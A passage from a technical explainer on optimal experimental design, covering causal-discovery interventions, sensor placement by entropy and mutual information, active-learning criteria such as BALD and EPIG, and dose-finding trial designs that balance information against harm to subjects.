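nats per night. Even at u = 0, which means making him sleep exactly his average every night, the lower bound is 28 nights. Steady sleep would halve the variance of his mood if sleep is a cause of it, and would have no effect otherwise. But at u = 0 she would learn nothing about whether the weight is 1 or 0.8. The direction of the arrow can show up in the variance, whereas the size of the effect, once she knows the noise and the direction, shows up only when she moves sleep away from its average.

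These results rest on several assumptions:

- Every effect is linear, so doubling u doubles the response.
- The noise is Gaussian, and its variance doesn't depend on u.
- Each intervention is perfect and sets a single variable.
- The graph has no loops and no hidden common causes.
- The experimenter knows the permitted range of every variable, as well as limits on the possible edge weights and noise variances.

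The first two produce the upward curve. The last matters most for side effects, because the algorithm cannot check the ranges it is given.

### How FOCUS spends its samples

The best mix of interventions depends on the true model, so FOCUS estimates that model after each sample by finding the graph, weights and noise variances that make the data most probable. It then finds the alternative that is hardest to rule out under the current mix, and shifts the mix toward the interventions that would produce the most evidence against it. It stops when the accumulated evidence against every alternative is large enough.

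To avoid neglecting any action, FOCUS must also try the least-used one next whenever it has tried that action fewer than √t times by round t. With six variables there are 13 actions, one passive and 12 at the limits, so this rule forces FOCUS to cycle through all 13 until round 169. By then it has made 13 passive observations and 156 extreme interventions, pushing every variable to each end of its range 13 times, whether or not earlier results suggest that this is useful.

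Xu and Zhang tested the algorithm on simulated systems of five, six and seven variables. Each possible arrow was present with probability 0.3, except in two further six-variable tests that used 0.4 and 0.5. The arrow weights were between 0.15 and 1.5 in absolute value, the noise variances were between 0.8 and 1.2, and the range for every variable was −2 to 2. They set a target accuracy of 0.07 for the estimated weights and ran each setting 1,000 times with new random systems.

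FOCUS was compared with a version that picks its actions at random and with two earlier methods, all using the same set of actions and the same number of samples. FOCUS improved slightly more slowly at first, but soon recovered the graph and the weights more accurately than the others. The graph was often correct well before the weights settled, which is consistent with needing fewer samples to find an arrow's direction than to measure its strength.

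All four methods could intervene only at −2 and 2, so these experiments show the value of choosing well among extreme interventions. They don't compare extreme values with moderate ones, so the claim that extremes are better depends on the proof.

FOCUS also has a guaranteed upper limit on the average number of samples, and this limit grows with ln(1/δ), as the lower bound does. The stopping time in the simulations grew the same way. But the guarantee contains a constant that depends on the assumed limits for the weights and noise, and with the values from the six-variable experiments it works out to less than 10⁻¹². The upper limit is then more than a trillion times the lower bound, so an experimenter can't use it to predict how long a real run would take.

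Xu and Zhang argue for saving samples partly on ethical grounds, since a clinical trial that runs too long may expose more patients to an inferior treatment. But their objective counts only the number of samples, so a day of passive observation counts the same as a day with a variable at its limit. The algorithm therefore doesn't use a few more samples to allow milder interventions.

### When a middle value teaches more

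Earlier methods often chose only the variable to intervene on and left its value to the experimenter. *ABCD-Strategy* (Agrawal, Squires and colleagues, 2019) picks the variables whose manipulation is expected to reduce uncertainty about the graph the most. In one example, the experimenter knows the order of the variables in a chain but not where the causation starts. The best choice is the middle variable, because the result shows which half contains the starting point. With unlimited samples per intervention, three interventions are enough for a chain of 15.

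Experiments use large intervention values because samples are scarce. With unlimited samples, the value would hardly matter, since even a tiny shift in the averages would eventually become visible.

In *Interventions, Where and How?*, Tigas, Annadani and colleagues (2022) added the choice of value. Their method, CBED, looks for the variable and value with the highest expected information gain. It allows nonlinear effects, so the endpoint proof no longer applies and CBED has to search. For each variable, it calculates the gain at a few values between −k and k, fits a Gaussian process to the results, and next tries a value where the gain looks high or is still very uncertain. The experimenter chooses k, which Tigas and colleagues suggest can depend on the application, for example when drug doses must stay within a fixed range.

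In a nonlinear model, the most informative intervention can lie well inside the range. Suppose extra sleep improves the volunteer's mood only up to a point. In one model, u extra hours raise it by 1 − e^(−u), and in another by 1 − e^(−u/2). Both predictions start at 0 and level off at 1, so they differ most in between, at about 1.4 hours. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, telling the models apart with 5 per cent error takes at least 22 nights at 1.4 extra hours and at least 234 nights at five.

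This depends on what she is unsure about. If the two models disagreed about the level at which the benefit stops, five hours would distinguish them well, and she would again have a reason to go to the limit. Any protection an interior optimum gives against side effects is accidental, as it is when runs are moved inwards to guard against a curved response.

Tigas and colleagues compared three rules for choosing the value of an intervention on simulated nonlinear systems of 50 variables. Searching for the most informative value worked best. Setting the variable to zero was worse, and drawing a value at random from those already observed was worse still. In a linear model, one might expect zero to do worse than a random value, because it gives no information about the size of an effect. They tentatively suggest that the model is already fairly certain about the regions where most of the data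 lie, so new samples there add little. If this is right, there is reason to choose values outside those regions even when the most informative value isn't at the limit.

Some interventions have no amplitude to choose. In a test on simulated gene networks, the researchers imitated gene knockouts, which switch a gene off completely, so they fixed the value at zero. The selector chose only which gene to switch off.

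### Taking the range from past data

An experimenter who doesn't know what range is safe can start from the values the system has already taken on its own. *Observational and Interventional Causal Learning for Regret-Minimizing Control* (Reiser, 2022) does this in a method meant to recommend ways to improve a person's mood. To avoid relying on expert knowledge of each variable, the method fits a Gaussian to the variable's past values and allows interventions only between the 5th and 95th percentiles, 1.64 standard deviations on either side of the average.

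If the volunteer's sleep has a standard deviation of one hour, this rule limits the experimenter to changes of 1.64 hours. She then needs at least 49 nights to tell a weight of 1 from 0.8, about eight times the minimum of 6 nights with five-hour changes.

Reiser designed his method to produce good outcomes rather than information, but it still uses extreme values. When the effects are linear, the best outcome also lies at one end of the range, so the program tries only the two ends. To test whether the recommended value helps, the program sometimes switches to an alternative value. Reiser notes that a larger gap between the two would make the statistical tests more reliable, but he chooses the median as the alternative because users might be unhappy if an intervention left them worse off than doing nothing. Compared with using the opposite end of the range, this halves the gap, which in a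 linear model cuts the precision of the estimated effect to a quarter for the same number of samples.

Even with these restrictions, interventions helped in his simulations. *Regret*, the average difference between the best achievable outcome and the actual one, fell from 1.7 with no interventions to 1.0 with an intervention at every step.

A range taken from past data is only a rough guide to safety, because a variable that has fluctuated dangerously gets a wide range. The rule also treats each variable separately and ignores duration, although sleeping an hour and a half less than usual every night for a month is different from doing so occasionally.

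If the experimenter updates the range as she goes and includes the values she set herself, each intervention at a limit widens the next range. If she intervenes on a quarter of all days, split equally between the two limits, the range settles at about one and a half times its original width. If she intervenes on more than 37 per cent of days, the range grows indefinitely. To prevent this, she has to calculate the range from passive observations only.

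The selection rules in FOCUS and CBED contain no term for harm, and Reiser's counts only the effect on the variable he wants to improve. In all three, the only general protection against large disturbances is the range, which a person sets directly or through a chosen formula. To set it well, that person must know beforehand how far each variable can safely go, but for some machines engineers have to learn those limits from the same experiments.

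## Placing sensors, where the question asked moves the best measurements

In the cases so far, each setting determined both what the experimenter learned and how far she pushed the system from its normal state. A sensor, such as a thermometer on a wall, measures the system without changing it, so an extreme design only means putting the thermometer in a corner. Some criteria still place sensors at the border of the area, but because the measurements disturb nothing, it is easier to see how much the best placement depends on what the experimenter wants to learn.

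### A model in which neighbours resemble each other

An engineer wants to know the temperature everywhere on an office floor but has only a few thermometers. She needs a model of how temperatures in different places are related, usually a Gaussian process, the distribution over whole curves that robust designs also use. It gives the temperatures at any finite set of places a joint Gaussian distribution. She specifies the mean temperature at each place and a *kernel*, a function that gives the covariance between the temperatures at any two places. In most kernels the covariance falls with distance, so nearby places tend to have similar temperatures.

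Five places lie in a row, one metre apart. The temperature at each has variance 1, and the correlation between the temperatures at two places is 0.5 to the power of the distance in metres. Neighbours have a correlation of 0.5, and the two ends have a correlation of 0.0625. A perfect thermometer at one place leaves a variance of 1 − ρ² at any other, where ρ is their correlation. The remaining variance is 0.75 one metre away and 0.94 two metres away.

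The remaining variance doesn't depend on the temperature the thermometer shows. Krause, Singh and Guestrin point out in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* (2008) that an engineer who knows the kernel can therefore choose every location before she switches on the first sensor. If she is unsure of the kernel, early readings can help her choose later locations.

### Why entropy sends sensors to the border

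When the noise is the same everywhere, maximum entropy sampling picks the sensors that give the most information about the whole temperature surface. For a Gaussian process, these are the sensors whose readings have the largest covariance determinant. The determinant is largest when the readings are as close to independent as possible, which favours places that are far apart, and the places farthest apart are on the border.

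With two sensors in the row of five, the determinant is 1 − ρ². This is 0.996 for the two ends and 0.938 for the second and fourth places, so the ends have higher entropy, though by only 0.03 nats.

Krause and colleagues call placing sensors along the walls of a room a waste of information. A sensor provides information about the area around it, and half of that area lies outside the room if the sensor is on a straight wall, or three-quarters if it is in a corner.

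The criterion is still in use. In *Optimal Experimental Design for Gaussian Processes via Column Subset Selection*, Chen, Ji and Saibaba (2026) place sensors for a thin liquid film and for sea surface temperature by maximising expected information gain, which they describe as closely related to maximum entropy. Their placements gave more accurate reconstructions than an established method that relies on patterns from past data.

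### Information about the places without sensors

Krause and colleagues use a different criterion, which Caselton and Zidek proposed in 1984. If A is the set of places with sensors and U the set without, it maximises the mutual information

I(A; U) = H(U) − H(U | A).

This is Lindley's criterion with the temperatures at the places without sensors as the unknowns. The table compares four ways to place two perfect sensors in the row.

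| Sensors at places | Entropy of the readings, relative to independent ones (nats) | Mutual information with the other three places (nats) | Average variance left at the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | −0.002 | 0.286 | 0.79 |
| 2 and 5 | −0.008 | 0.391 | 0.73 |
| 2 and 4 | −0.032 | 0.479 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.144 | 0.280 | 0.81 |

Mutual information is highest when the sensors are in the second and fourth places, where each has an unsensed neighbour on both sides. This placement also leaves the smallest average variance.

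The entropy of all five temperatures is fixed, so the sensors whose readings have the highest entropy leave the lowest joint entropy at the other places. Entropy still does worse here because the two designs leave different places without sensors. With sensors at the ends, the unsensed places are 2, 3 and 4, which are neighbours and partly predictable from one another. Before any sensor takes a reading, their joint entropy is already 0.22 nats lower than that of places 1, 3 and 5. This difference counts in the end sensors' favour under the entropy criterion, while mutual information measures only the uncertainty that the sensors remove.

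Finding the best set is computationally hard for both criteria, so programs usually add one sensor at a time. For mutual information, the score of a new place y is

H(y | places already chosen) − H(y | all the other unchosen places).

The first term is high if you can't predict the temperature at y from the existing sensors. The second is high if you can't predict it even from temperatures across the rest of the floor, as in a cupboard with its own heater. The entropy criterion uses only the first term, so it would put a sensor in the cupboard, although a sensor there reveals little about the office.

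In the row of five, the three inner places tie for the first sensor. A program that places sensors one at a time and starts at place 2 then adds place 4 and reaches the best design, but one that starts at place 3 gets at most 0.367 nats, 77 per cent of the best. Krause and colleagues prove that on a fine enough grid this method achieves at least about 63 per cent of the maximum, apart from a small error term. In a test with 16 possible places and up to five sensors, its result was always within 5 per cent of the maximum.

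Mutual information is zero when all five places have sensors, because no unsensed place remains to learn about, so it is a sensible guide only when sensors are scarce. Caselton, Zidek and others later argued against using it when the sensed places account for much of the total uncertainty. They also objected that it requires an accurate model of the whole area, while entropy requires one only for the chosen places. Krause and colleagues reply that methods for estimating such models have improved, and they tested the criterion on two sets of real measurements.

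### Tests on office temperatures and rainfall

The first data set came from 46 temperature sensors that took readings every 30 seconds in a laboratory in Berkeley. Krause and colleagues used three days of data to estimate the model and choose sensor locations, and the next two days to test how well readings from the chosen sensors predicted the rest. The second data set contained daily rainfall from 1949 to 1994 in 167 regions of Washington and Oregon, about 50 kilometres apart.

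Sensors placed using mutual information predicted temperature better than sensors placed using entropy in almost all cases. The advantage was clearer for rainfall, where placement by entropy often required several more sensors to reach the same accuracy. Entropy again led to more of the sensors being near the border.

When the researchers placed 22 sensors in the laboratory, however, the mutual information design put most of them away from the middle, along two opposite sides where the temperature varied in the most complicated way. Its predicted variance was lower than the entropy design's almost everywhere.

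The kernel also made a large difference. One version assumed that correlation depends only on distance, and another let it vary across the laboratory. The flexible version, estimated from 10 sensors, predicted about as well as the simple one estimated from 40. Good results with mutual information therefore depend partly on a good model, as its critics had said.

The researchers also tested how well the methods did when only 12 places in the laboratory were of interest. They compared mutual information, which they computed without regard to this choice, with D-optimality and other classical criteria aimed at the 12 targets. Mutual information still had the lowest error whenever more than one sensor was used. In a similar test on 111 of the rainfall regions, D-optimality did slightly better, but mutual information did better when the test covered all 167 regions.

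This is weak evidence against aiming at a target. The classical methods calculated what share of a very large number of measurements each place should get, and the researchers then put one sensor at each of the places with the largest shares. Two neighbouring places can both have large shares even though one sensor would be enough for both.

Choosing sensors to learn about a particular target also creates a difficulty for programs that add one sensor at a time. Krause and colleagues give an example with three places, in which the engineer wants to know only the temperature at the third. A sensor at the first place gives 0.144 nats of information about it. A sensor at the second gives none, so a program that scores each sensor alone would give it a score of zero. Yet the two sensors together give 0.347 nats, because the second reading removes an unrelated influence from the first.

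### MacKay's three criteria

The choice between entropy and mutual information is part of a more general question: what should the measurements provide information about? MacKay (1992) studied this question in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, for a program that fits a curve to data and chooses where to measure next. He considered three answers and derived a criterion from each.

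If the goal is to learn the model's parameters, the best place to measure is where the prediction is least certain, as with the straight line. That is often at the edge of the input range, beyond the existing data. For example, if the row of five has a single sensor in the middle, the remaining variance is 0.94 at the ends and 0.75 at the places in between, so the next sensor goes to an end. The program will keep measuring at the edges as long as the predictions are least certain there. This is a fault only if the experimenter doesn't care what happens at the edges, in which case she has given the program the wrong target.

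Another answer is the height of the curve in a region she cares about. For a single point u in that region, the gain from a reading at x is

−½ ln(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between the reading and the height of the curve at u. A very uncertain reading now has no value unless it is related to something in the region.

The third question is which of two models is correct. To answer it, the program should measure where the models' predictions differ most relative to the noise. For the volunteer whose mood levelled off with extra sleep, that point was about 1.4 hours, well inside the range.

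All three criteria assume that the true curve is among those the model allows, and MacKay warns that this may be their main weakness.

### Predictions instead of parameters

In machine learning, programs that choose their own training data have mostly been designed to learn about a model's parameters. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) introduced a common criterion, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. BALD is the expected information gain about the parameters. It is high where plausible versions of the model each make confident but conflicting predictions.

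Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, object that BALD takes no account of which inputs the model will have to deal with, so it can favour data of little relevance. They propose the *expected predictive information gain*, or EPIG, which revives MacKay's idea of averaging over a region of interest. If y is the outcome at a candidate input x, and y* is a future outcome at an input x* drawn from those the model will meet in use, then

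EPIG(x) = average over x* of I(y; y*).

To see how large the difference can be, suppose a program has to predict parcel delivery times. Of all parcels, 95 per cent stay in the home country and the rest go in equal numbers to ten remote islands. Each destination has an unknown average delivery time, independent of the others. Individual delivery times vary around this average with variance 1. The prior variance of the average is 1 for the home country and 4 for each island.

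The program can track 12 parcels. Tracking one at home gives 0.35 nats of information about the parameters, and tracking one to an island gives 0.80. Under BALD, the program therefore tracks one parcel to each of the ten islands, then one at home, then another to an island. Under EPIG, it tracks all 12 at home, because each island matters for only one prediction in 200.

The average squared error of the estimated delays, weighted by how many parcels go to each destination, falls from 1.15 to 0.51 with BALD and to 0.27 with EPIG. BALD reduces the program's uncertainty about its parameters more than EPIG does, but most of those parameters rarely affect a prediction.

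Bickford Smith and colleagues report that EPIG also led to better predictions than BALD across a range of real datasets and models. The main argument for BALD is that the experimenter may not know in advance how the model will be used. Houlsby and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer information about parameters. If the company later sends parcels only to the islands, the program trained with EPIG has an error of 4, compared with 0.76 for the one trained with BALD.

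### Ordinary targets and extreme measurements

When the response is a straight line, a selector will choose an extreme setting even if the experimenter asks only about normal conditions, because the same slope determines the response everywhere and a large setting measures it most precisely. Suppose the dial runs from −10 to 10, the intercept is known, and the slope's prior variance and the noise variance are both 1. If the experimenter wants to predict only one future reading, at setting 1, a reading at 1 gives 0.14 nats of information about it, a reading at 3 gives 0.30 and a reading at 10 gives 0.34.

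The last part of the range is less valuable when the target is the prediction rather than the slope. A reading at 3 gives about seven-eighths as much information about the prediction as a reading at 10, but only half as much about the slope. A small penalty of 0.01 nats for every unit on the dial therefore lowers the best setting for the prediction to 4.4, but leaves the best setting for learning the slope at 10.

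Measuring at the ends of the range is still better when the intercept is also unknown. Suppose the range runs from −1 to 1, but the experimenter cares only about predictions in the inner half, from −0.5 to 0.5. If she puts half her n runs at each of −0.5 and 0.5, the average variance of those predictions is 1.33σ²/n. If she puts half at each of −1 and 1, it falls to 1.08σ²/n. She therefore predicts the inner half better by measuring outside it, provided the response is a straight line.

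The row of thermometers behaves differently because its model links distant places only weakly. Sensors at the two ends leave 88 per cent of the variance at the middle place, while sensors at the second and fourth places leave 60 per cent. If a machine's responses at high and low settings are linked as weakly, there is no reason to measure at the limit when the goal is to predict normal operation. But if the model ties the two together, as a straight line does, the selector will still choose the largest setting allowed.

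## Choosing drug doses when the informative dose may harm

If a response rises in a straight line with the dose, a larger dose always gives more information. But many responses to drugs level off, which statisticians call *saturation*. Once nearly every patient has a toxic reaction, raising the dose can't produce many more reactions. Saturation weakens the case for the largest dose, but the most informative doses can still harm many people.

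### Toxic reactions on a logistic curve

Suppose each subject takes a dose x and either has a toxic reaction or doesn't. The usual model for the probability of a reaction is the S-shaped *logistic curve*,

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βx)),

where α and β set its position and steepness. One subject at dose x adds

p(1 − p) f(x) f(x)ᵀ

to the information matrix, where f(x) has the entries 1 and x, as for a line. For a line with constant noise, the factor in front is the same everywhere. Here it is 0.25 at the dose where half the subjects react and only 0.01 where 99 per cent do, because an outcome that is almost certain reveals little.

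Let u be the absolute value of α + βx, which measures how far a dose x is from the dose at which half the subjects react. If the experimenter gives half the subjects a dose at distance u above that one and the other half a dose at distance u below it, the square root of det F is proportional to u p(1 − p).

| Distance u | Share who react at the two doses | u p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% and 73% | 0.197 |
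| 1.54 | 18% and 82% | 0.224 |
| 3 | 5% and 95% | 0.136 |
| 5 | 0.7% and 99.3% | 0.033 |

*On the de la Garza Phenomenon* (Yang, 2009) cites an earlier proof that optimal designs for the logistic curve need only two doses. When any dose is allowed, the D-optimal doses are those with reaction probabilities of about 0.18 and 0.82.

Although the doses are interior, half of all subjects have a toxic reaction, and at the higher dose more than four in five do. As in the Minnesota tests on mice, the harmful reactions are also the data, so locating the curve precisely requires a good number of them.

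The best design also returns to the limit if the highest permitted dose is below the 82 per cent dose. It then gives half the subjects that highest dose, and raising the limit would provide more information.

### An effect with an unknown plateau

For a drug's benefit, statisticians often use the *Emax model*. The average response is

E₀ + Emax × x / (x + h),

where E₀ is the response without the drug, Emax is the most the drug can add, and h is the *half-effect dose*, which produces half of that maximum. Suppose that doses can run from 0 to 150 mg, that h is 25 mg and that the noise is the same at every dose.

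Yang shows that if we write c = 1/(x + h), the information matrix has the same form as for a parabola in c, apart from a matrix that doesn't depend on the design. The D-optimal design for a parabola puts a third of the runs at each end and a third in the middle. Here c ranges from 1/25 = 0.04 to 1/175 = 0.0057, and its midpoint is 0.0229. Converting back to doses gives 0, 18.75 and 150 mg, and the middle dose has half the effect of the top one.

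A third of the subjects therefore receive the maximum dose, although the response has nearly levelled off there. The plateau of the Emax curve is unknown, and the highest dose is the best place to measure it. The logistic curve's plateau doesn't need to be measured because it is known in advance to be 100 per cent.

Raising the dose limit helps only a little, however. Doubling it to 300 mg would reduce the number of subjects needed for the same det F by 14 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the dose-response curve were a straight line. Even removing the limit would reduce the number by only 27 per cent. Halving the limit to 75 mg would require 31 per cent more subjects, which may be worthwhile if 150 mg is much more dangerous than 75 mg.

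For a response that grows exponentially with dose, Yang proves that three doses, including the highest, are always enough. Some toxicological responses fall again at high doses. Hyun, Yang and Flournoy (2011) study two models of this kind in *A Procedure for Finding an Improved Upper Bound*. For one of the models, they prove that an optimal design includes the lowest dose in the range, but not that it must include the highest.

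How an optimal design divides observations among doses also depends on what the trial is meant to find out. *Optimal designs for dose-finding experiments in toxicity studies* (2009) gives designs for estimating an effective dose on a range from 0 to 1. They put more than half of the observations at an interior dose and 9 to 14 per cent at the maximum. By contrast, *Optimal designs for active controlled dose finding trials with efficacy-toxicity outcomes* (2016) considers a trial that compares a new drug with an established one, using Emax models for both benefit and toxicity. In its example, the design splits the patients on the new drug equally among three doses.

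### The best doses depend on the answer

The experimenter must guess α and β to find the 18 and 82 per cent doses. Statisticians call a design *locally optimal* if it is best when that guess is right.

In the Emax example, a wrong guess about the half-effect dose changes only the middle dose. If the guess is 25 mg but the true value is 5 mg, the design uses a middle dose of 18.75 mg when the best is 4.7 mg. Its *D-efficiency* is then 71 per cent, which means the best design would need only 71 per cent as many subjects for the same det F. An experimenter who knows little about the curve can therefore be surer of the two extreme doses than of the middle one.

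*Failure of Optimal Design Theory?* (Cui, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes using such designs in toxicology. In the summer of 2022, a toxicologist tested 8,163 sea urchin embryos at doses he chose from experience. The fitted curves gave a D-optimal design with three doses, about 6, 161 and 4,392 units, and a third of the embryos at each. The top dose was finite although the researchers had set no upper limit.

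In December they ran a design that balanced D-optimality against precision in estimating the dose at which half the embryos no longer develop normally. By then that dose appeared to have fallen from about 12 units to about 1, and the new curve fitted the data poorly. They suspect a genetic shift in the animals.

Cui and colleagues later compared four designs using the parameters estimated from each of four data sets. The toxicologist's original design had the highest D-efficiency every time. The test was not entirely fair to the theory, since two of the other designs were aimed partly at the half-effect dose. The two newest designs also had to include a control group and a group at 10,000 units, which together took over 40 per cent of the embryos. The toxicologists' requirements, not the information criterion, added the 10,000-unit dose, which was the most extreme and was meant to kill all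 the embryos.

Instead of relying on a single guess, researchers can update it during the trial. *Penalized and response-adaptive optimal designs. Application to dose finding* uses the current estimates to choose each new dose, and proves that the estimates converge to the true values if the number of permitted doses is finite. The early doses still depend on the first guess.

### Two drugs at once

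With two drugs, the design region is a square. After rescaling, each dose runs from −1 to 1, and the probability of a reaction follows a logistic curve in

η = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂.

For a linear model with constant noise, the best runs are always at the corners. Tong, Volkmer and Yang (2013), in *Analytic Solutions for D-optimal Factorial Designs under Generalized Linear Models*, work out when this is still true for curves such as the logistic. They first find the best way to divide the subjects among the four corners. Let D be the determinant of the resulting information matrix, and let ν(η) be the weight p(1 − p). The corners alone are D-optimal for the whole square if and only if

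ν(β₀ + aβ₁ + bβ₂) h(a, b) ≤ ¾ D

for every pair of doses a and b in the square. Here h is a quadratic expression that depends on the shares and weights at the corners. The condition is the equivalence theorem for three parameters. Dividing both sides by D/4 turns it into

ν(η) f(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ f(x) ≤ 3.

The quadratic part is largest at a corner of the square, while ν is largest where half the subjects react. The most informative doses are at the corners if the risk changes little enough across the square for the quadratic part to dominate.

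Suppose the drugs are equally toxic and half the subjects react at the centre of the square. Solving the condition numerically shows that the corners are best until the risk of a reaction at both maximum doses passes about 89 per cent. At that threshold, the design still gives a fifth of the subjects both maximum doses.

When the risk at the worst corner is high enough, the information criterion alone excludes it. Tong and colleagues show that, if only the four corners are available, the best design leaves one out when its value of 1/ν is at least the sum of the other three. If the risk is 27 per cent with both drugs at their minimum, 73 per cent with only one at its maximum and 95 per cent with both at their maximum, the best design puts a third of the subjects at each of the first three corners. It drops the 95 per cent corner because the outcome there is nearly certain. Even so, 58 per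 cent of the subjects react.

### A budget for harm

To protect subjects for their own sake, the experimenter has to include harm in the design problem. She can forbid certain doses, limit the average harm, or subtract a penalty for harm from the information measure.

Fedorov (1992), in *Optimal Design Construction With Constraints II*, shows how an average limit and a price are related. Let Ψ be a measure of uncertainty such as −ln det M, and Z the average harm per subject. A *constrained design* minimises Ψ while keeping Z at or below a budget. A penalised design minimises

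Ψ + λZ,

where λ is the price of harm. Fedorov proves that every penalised design also solves a constrained problem whose budget is the harm it causes. If some other design had less uncertainty and no more harm, it would have had a better penalised score. An experimenter who finds it easier to state a budget than a price can therefore try different values of λ until the harm is close to her budget.

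Forbidding doses has a different effect. The table compares three D-optimal designs for the logistic curve, each with enough subjects to give the same det F.

| Rule | Share of subjects and their risk | Subjects | Expected reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 50% at 0.18, 50% at 0.82 | 100 | 50 |
| Average risk at most 0.20 | 78% at 0.07, 22% at 0.67 | 137 | 27 |
| No dose with a risk above 0.20 | 50% at 0.03, 50% at 0.20 | 314 | 36 |

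The average limit needs fewer subjects than the ceiling and harms fewer people in total. But about 30 of its subjects take a dose that harms two in three people. The ceiling spares every subject that risk but requires a trial more than twice as large.

*Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (2011) addresses the related conflict between the interests of trial patients and future patients. In its scheme, each new dose minimises an expected loss given the doctors' current beliefs. The loss can describe the effect on the next patient or include the precision of the whole trial, as in the Bayesian D-optimal designs of Haines, Perevozskaya and Rosenberger (2003).

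*Optimal Exact Designs of Multiresponse Experiments* (2025) presents a method for finding designs that assign a whole number of subjects to each dose under simultaneous constraints on safety, efficacy and cost, where the cost depends partly on how many different doses the trial uses.

### What a safe ceiling costs

In *LORDs*, Sverdlov, Ryeznik and Wong (2025) calculate designs for early trials that measure benefit and toxicity together. Each patient has a toxic reaction, benefits without one, or has neither toxicity nor benefit. The four-parameter model uses one logistic curve for toxicity and another for benefit among patients without a toxic reaction. The researchers forbid doses above the *maximum tolerated dose*, which they define as the dose with a 20 per cent risk of toxicity.

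In one of their scenarios, the doses run from 0.3 to 320 mg and the maximum tolerated dose is 80 mg. Their D-optimal design gives 28 per cent of patients 0.3 mg, 36 per cent about 10 mg and 36 per cent 80 mg. Without that limit, the design for the same model and parameters gives about 26 per cent of patients 0.3 mg, 44 per cent 25 mg and 30 per cent 320 mg, a dose that would cause a toxic reaction in half the patients who took it.

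The ceiling therefore reduces the share of patients above the tolerated dose from 30 per cent to zero, and the expected rate of toxicity from 18 to 8 per cent. It also makes the design only about 71 per cent as efficient, so the trial needs about 40 per cent more patients for the same precision. Even with the extra patients, the number of toxic reactions falls by about a third, from 18 among 100 patients to 12 among 140.

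Sverdlov and colleagues also consider a stricter rule that forbids doses too low to be useful. Relative to the design with only the ceiling, the D-efficiency under this rule is 0.74 in the same scenario and 0.57 in a second. In the first scenario, the stricter rule also raises the expected toxicity from 8 to 10 per cent, because patients who would have taken 0.3 mg now take more.

A dose ceiling can also be too low for a trial to reveal much about toxicity. In another scenario, only 0.4 per cent of patients have a toxic reaction at 320 mg. Adding a dose of about 1,000 mg increases the D-efficiency 5.4 times, but it also raises the expected share of patients with a toxic reaction about fortyfold, from under 0.2 per cent to 7 per cent. The logistic curve saturates only at its top, so when the permitted doses cover just the lower part, the optimal design still uses the highest dose allowed.

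The researchers compare their designs with a cautious rule that chooses doses one patient at a time. It raises the dose after a patient who neither benefits nor reacts, repeats it after a benefit and lowers it after a toxic reaction, without exceeding the highest dose that currently looks safe. In the scenario with the 80 mg ceiling, trial patients' rate of benefit without toxicity under this rule is 98 per cent of the rate at the best dose, compared with 85 per cent under the D-optimal design. But the cautious rule is only 42 per cent as efficient as the D-optimal design in that scenario, and only 2 per cent as efficient in the second.

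This comparison favours the optimal designs because it assumes the true parameters are known. The ceiling also depends on them. If patients are twice as sensitive as expected, the risk at 80 mg is 33 per cent, and more than a third of the patients take that dose. The cautious rule can respond to the first few reactions, whereas the fixed design would continue as planned.

### The form of the penalty

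Penalizing harm makes dangerous doses less attractive without restricting the dose range. In *Penalized optimal designs for dose-finding*, Pronzato (2010) uses a single coefficient to balance information against the penalty. He shows that, for suitable penalty functions, raising the coefficient concentrates the doses around those with the lowest penalty.

The condition on the cost function matters. In the example of the dial that runs from −10 to 10, the better meter gave ½ ln(1 + 100x²) nats, and subtracting a cost of 0.05x² lowered the best setting from 10 to 3.16.

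Another approach is to divide the information by the cost. Dragalin and Fedorov (2006) did this for dose-finding trials by dividing the information matrix by the total penalty. On the dial, the information matrix is proportional to x². Suppose that each run has a fixed cost c₀, such as staff time, and a harm of cx². The score is then

x² / (c₀ + cx²).

The selected setting rises to the limit of 10 whatever the value of c, even when harm is weighted very heavily, because a larger setting spreads the fixed cost over more information while the harm per unit of information stays the same.

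If the harm is cx⁴ instead, the score is x² / (c₀ + cx⁴). Setting its derivative to zero gives c₀ = cx⁴, so the best setting is

x = (c₀/c)^(1/4),

provided it lies within the range. At that point the harm costs exactly as much as the fixed part. More generally, for a harm of cxᵐ the ratio has an interior maximum only if m is greater than 2, meaning that harm grows faster than precision.

The measure of information also makes a difference. The table gives the best setting on the dial for four scores.

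| Score | Best setting |
|---|---|
| Nats minus 0.05x² | 3.16 |
| x² divided by (1 + 0.05x²) | 10 |
| Nats divided by (1 + 0.05x²) | 2.00 |
| x² divided by (1 + 0.01x⁴) | 3.16 |

Two of these scores use the same cost, 1 + 0.05x², but the one based on x² is highest at 10 and the one based on nats is highest at 2. Nats have diminishing returns within a single reading, whereas x² adds up over repeated readings. An experimenter who can repeat the run until a fixed budget runs out gets the most precision by maximising x² per unit of cost. If that leads her to a dangerous setting, she should check whether 0.05x² describes the danger accurately. The harm from a part breaking suddenly, or from a toxic reaction becoming fatal, rises more steeply than that.

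### When nobody knows the harm yet

To set a penalty, the experimenter needs to know how harm grows with the dose, but an early trial is run partly to find that out. An error in the penalty can remove its protection entirely. If the true harm on the dial is 0.05x² but she enters 0.005x², subtracting that from the information in nats puts the best setting at 9.9995, almost the limit.

Doctors can limit harm without putting a number on it by raising the dose in steps. *Optimal Approximate Designs for Comparison with Control in Dose-Escalation Studies* (Rosa and Harman, 2015) describes the usual rule for testing a new drug on healthy volunteers. The doctors fix a list of increasing doses and treat the volunteers in small groups. They can give a dose only after an earlier group has received the one below it, and they stop the trial if they observe an adverse effect. Rosa and Harman then look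 for the most informative way to assign doses and placebo without skipping a step, allowing for differences between groups.

This limits how many people a bad dose can reach, but the doctors may still not notice the danger in time. Suppose three volunteers take each dose, and the risks of harm at successive doses are 1, 5, 20 and 50 per cent. The chance that all three come through the 20 per cent dose unharmed is 0.8³, or 51 per cent, and the chance that the trial reaches the 50 per cent dose is 43 per cent. At most three people can be harmed before the trial stops, which is far better than giving half of a large group a dose with an 82 per cent risk. However, such small groups provide only weak evidence that a dose is safe.

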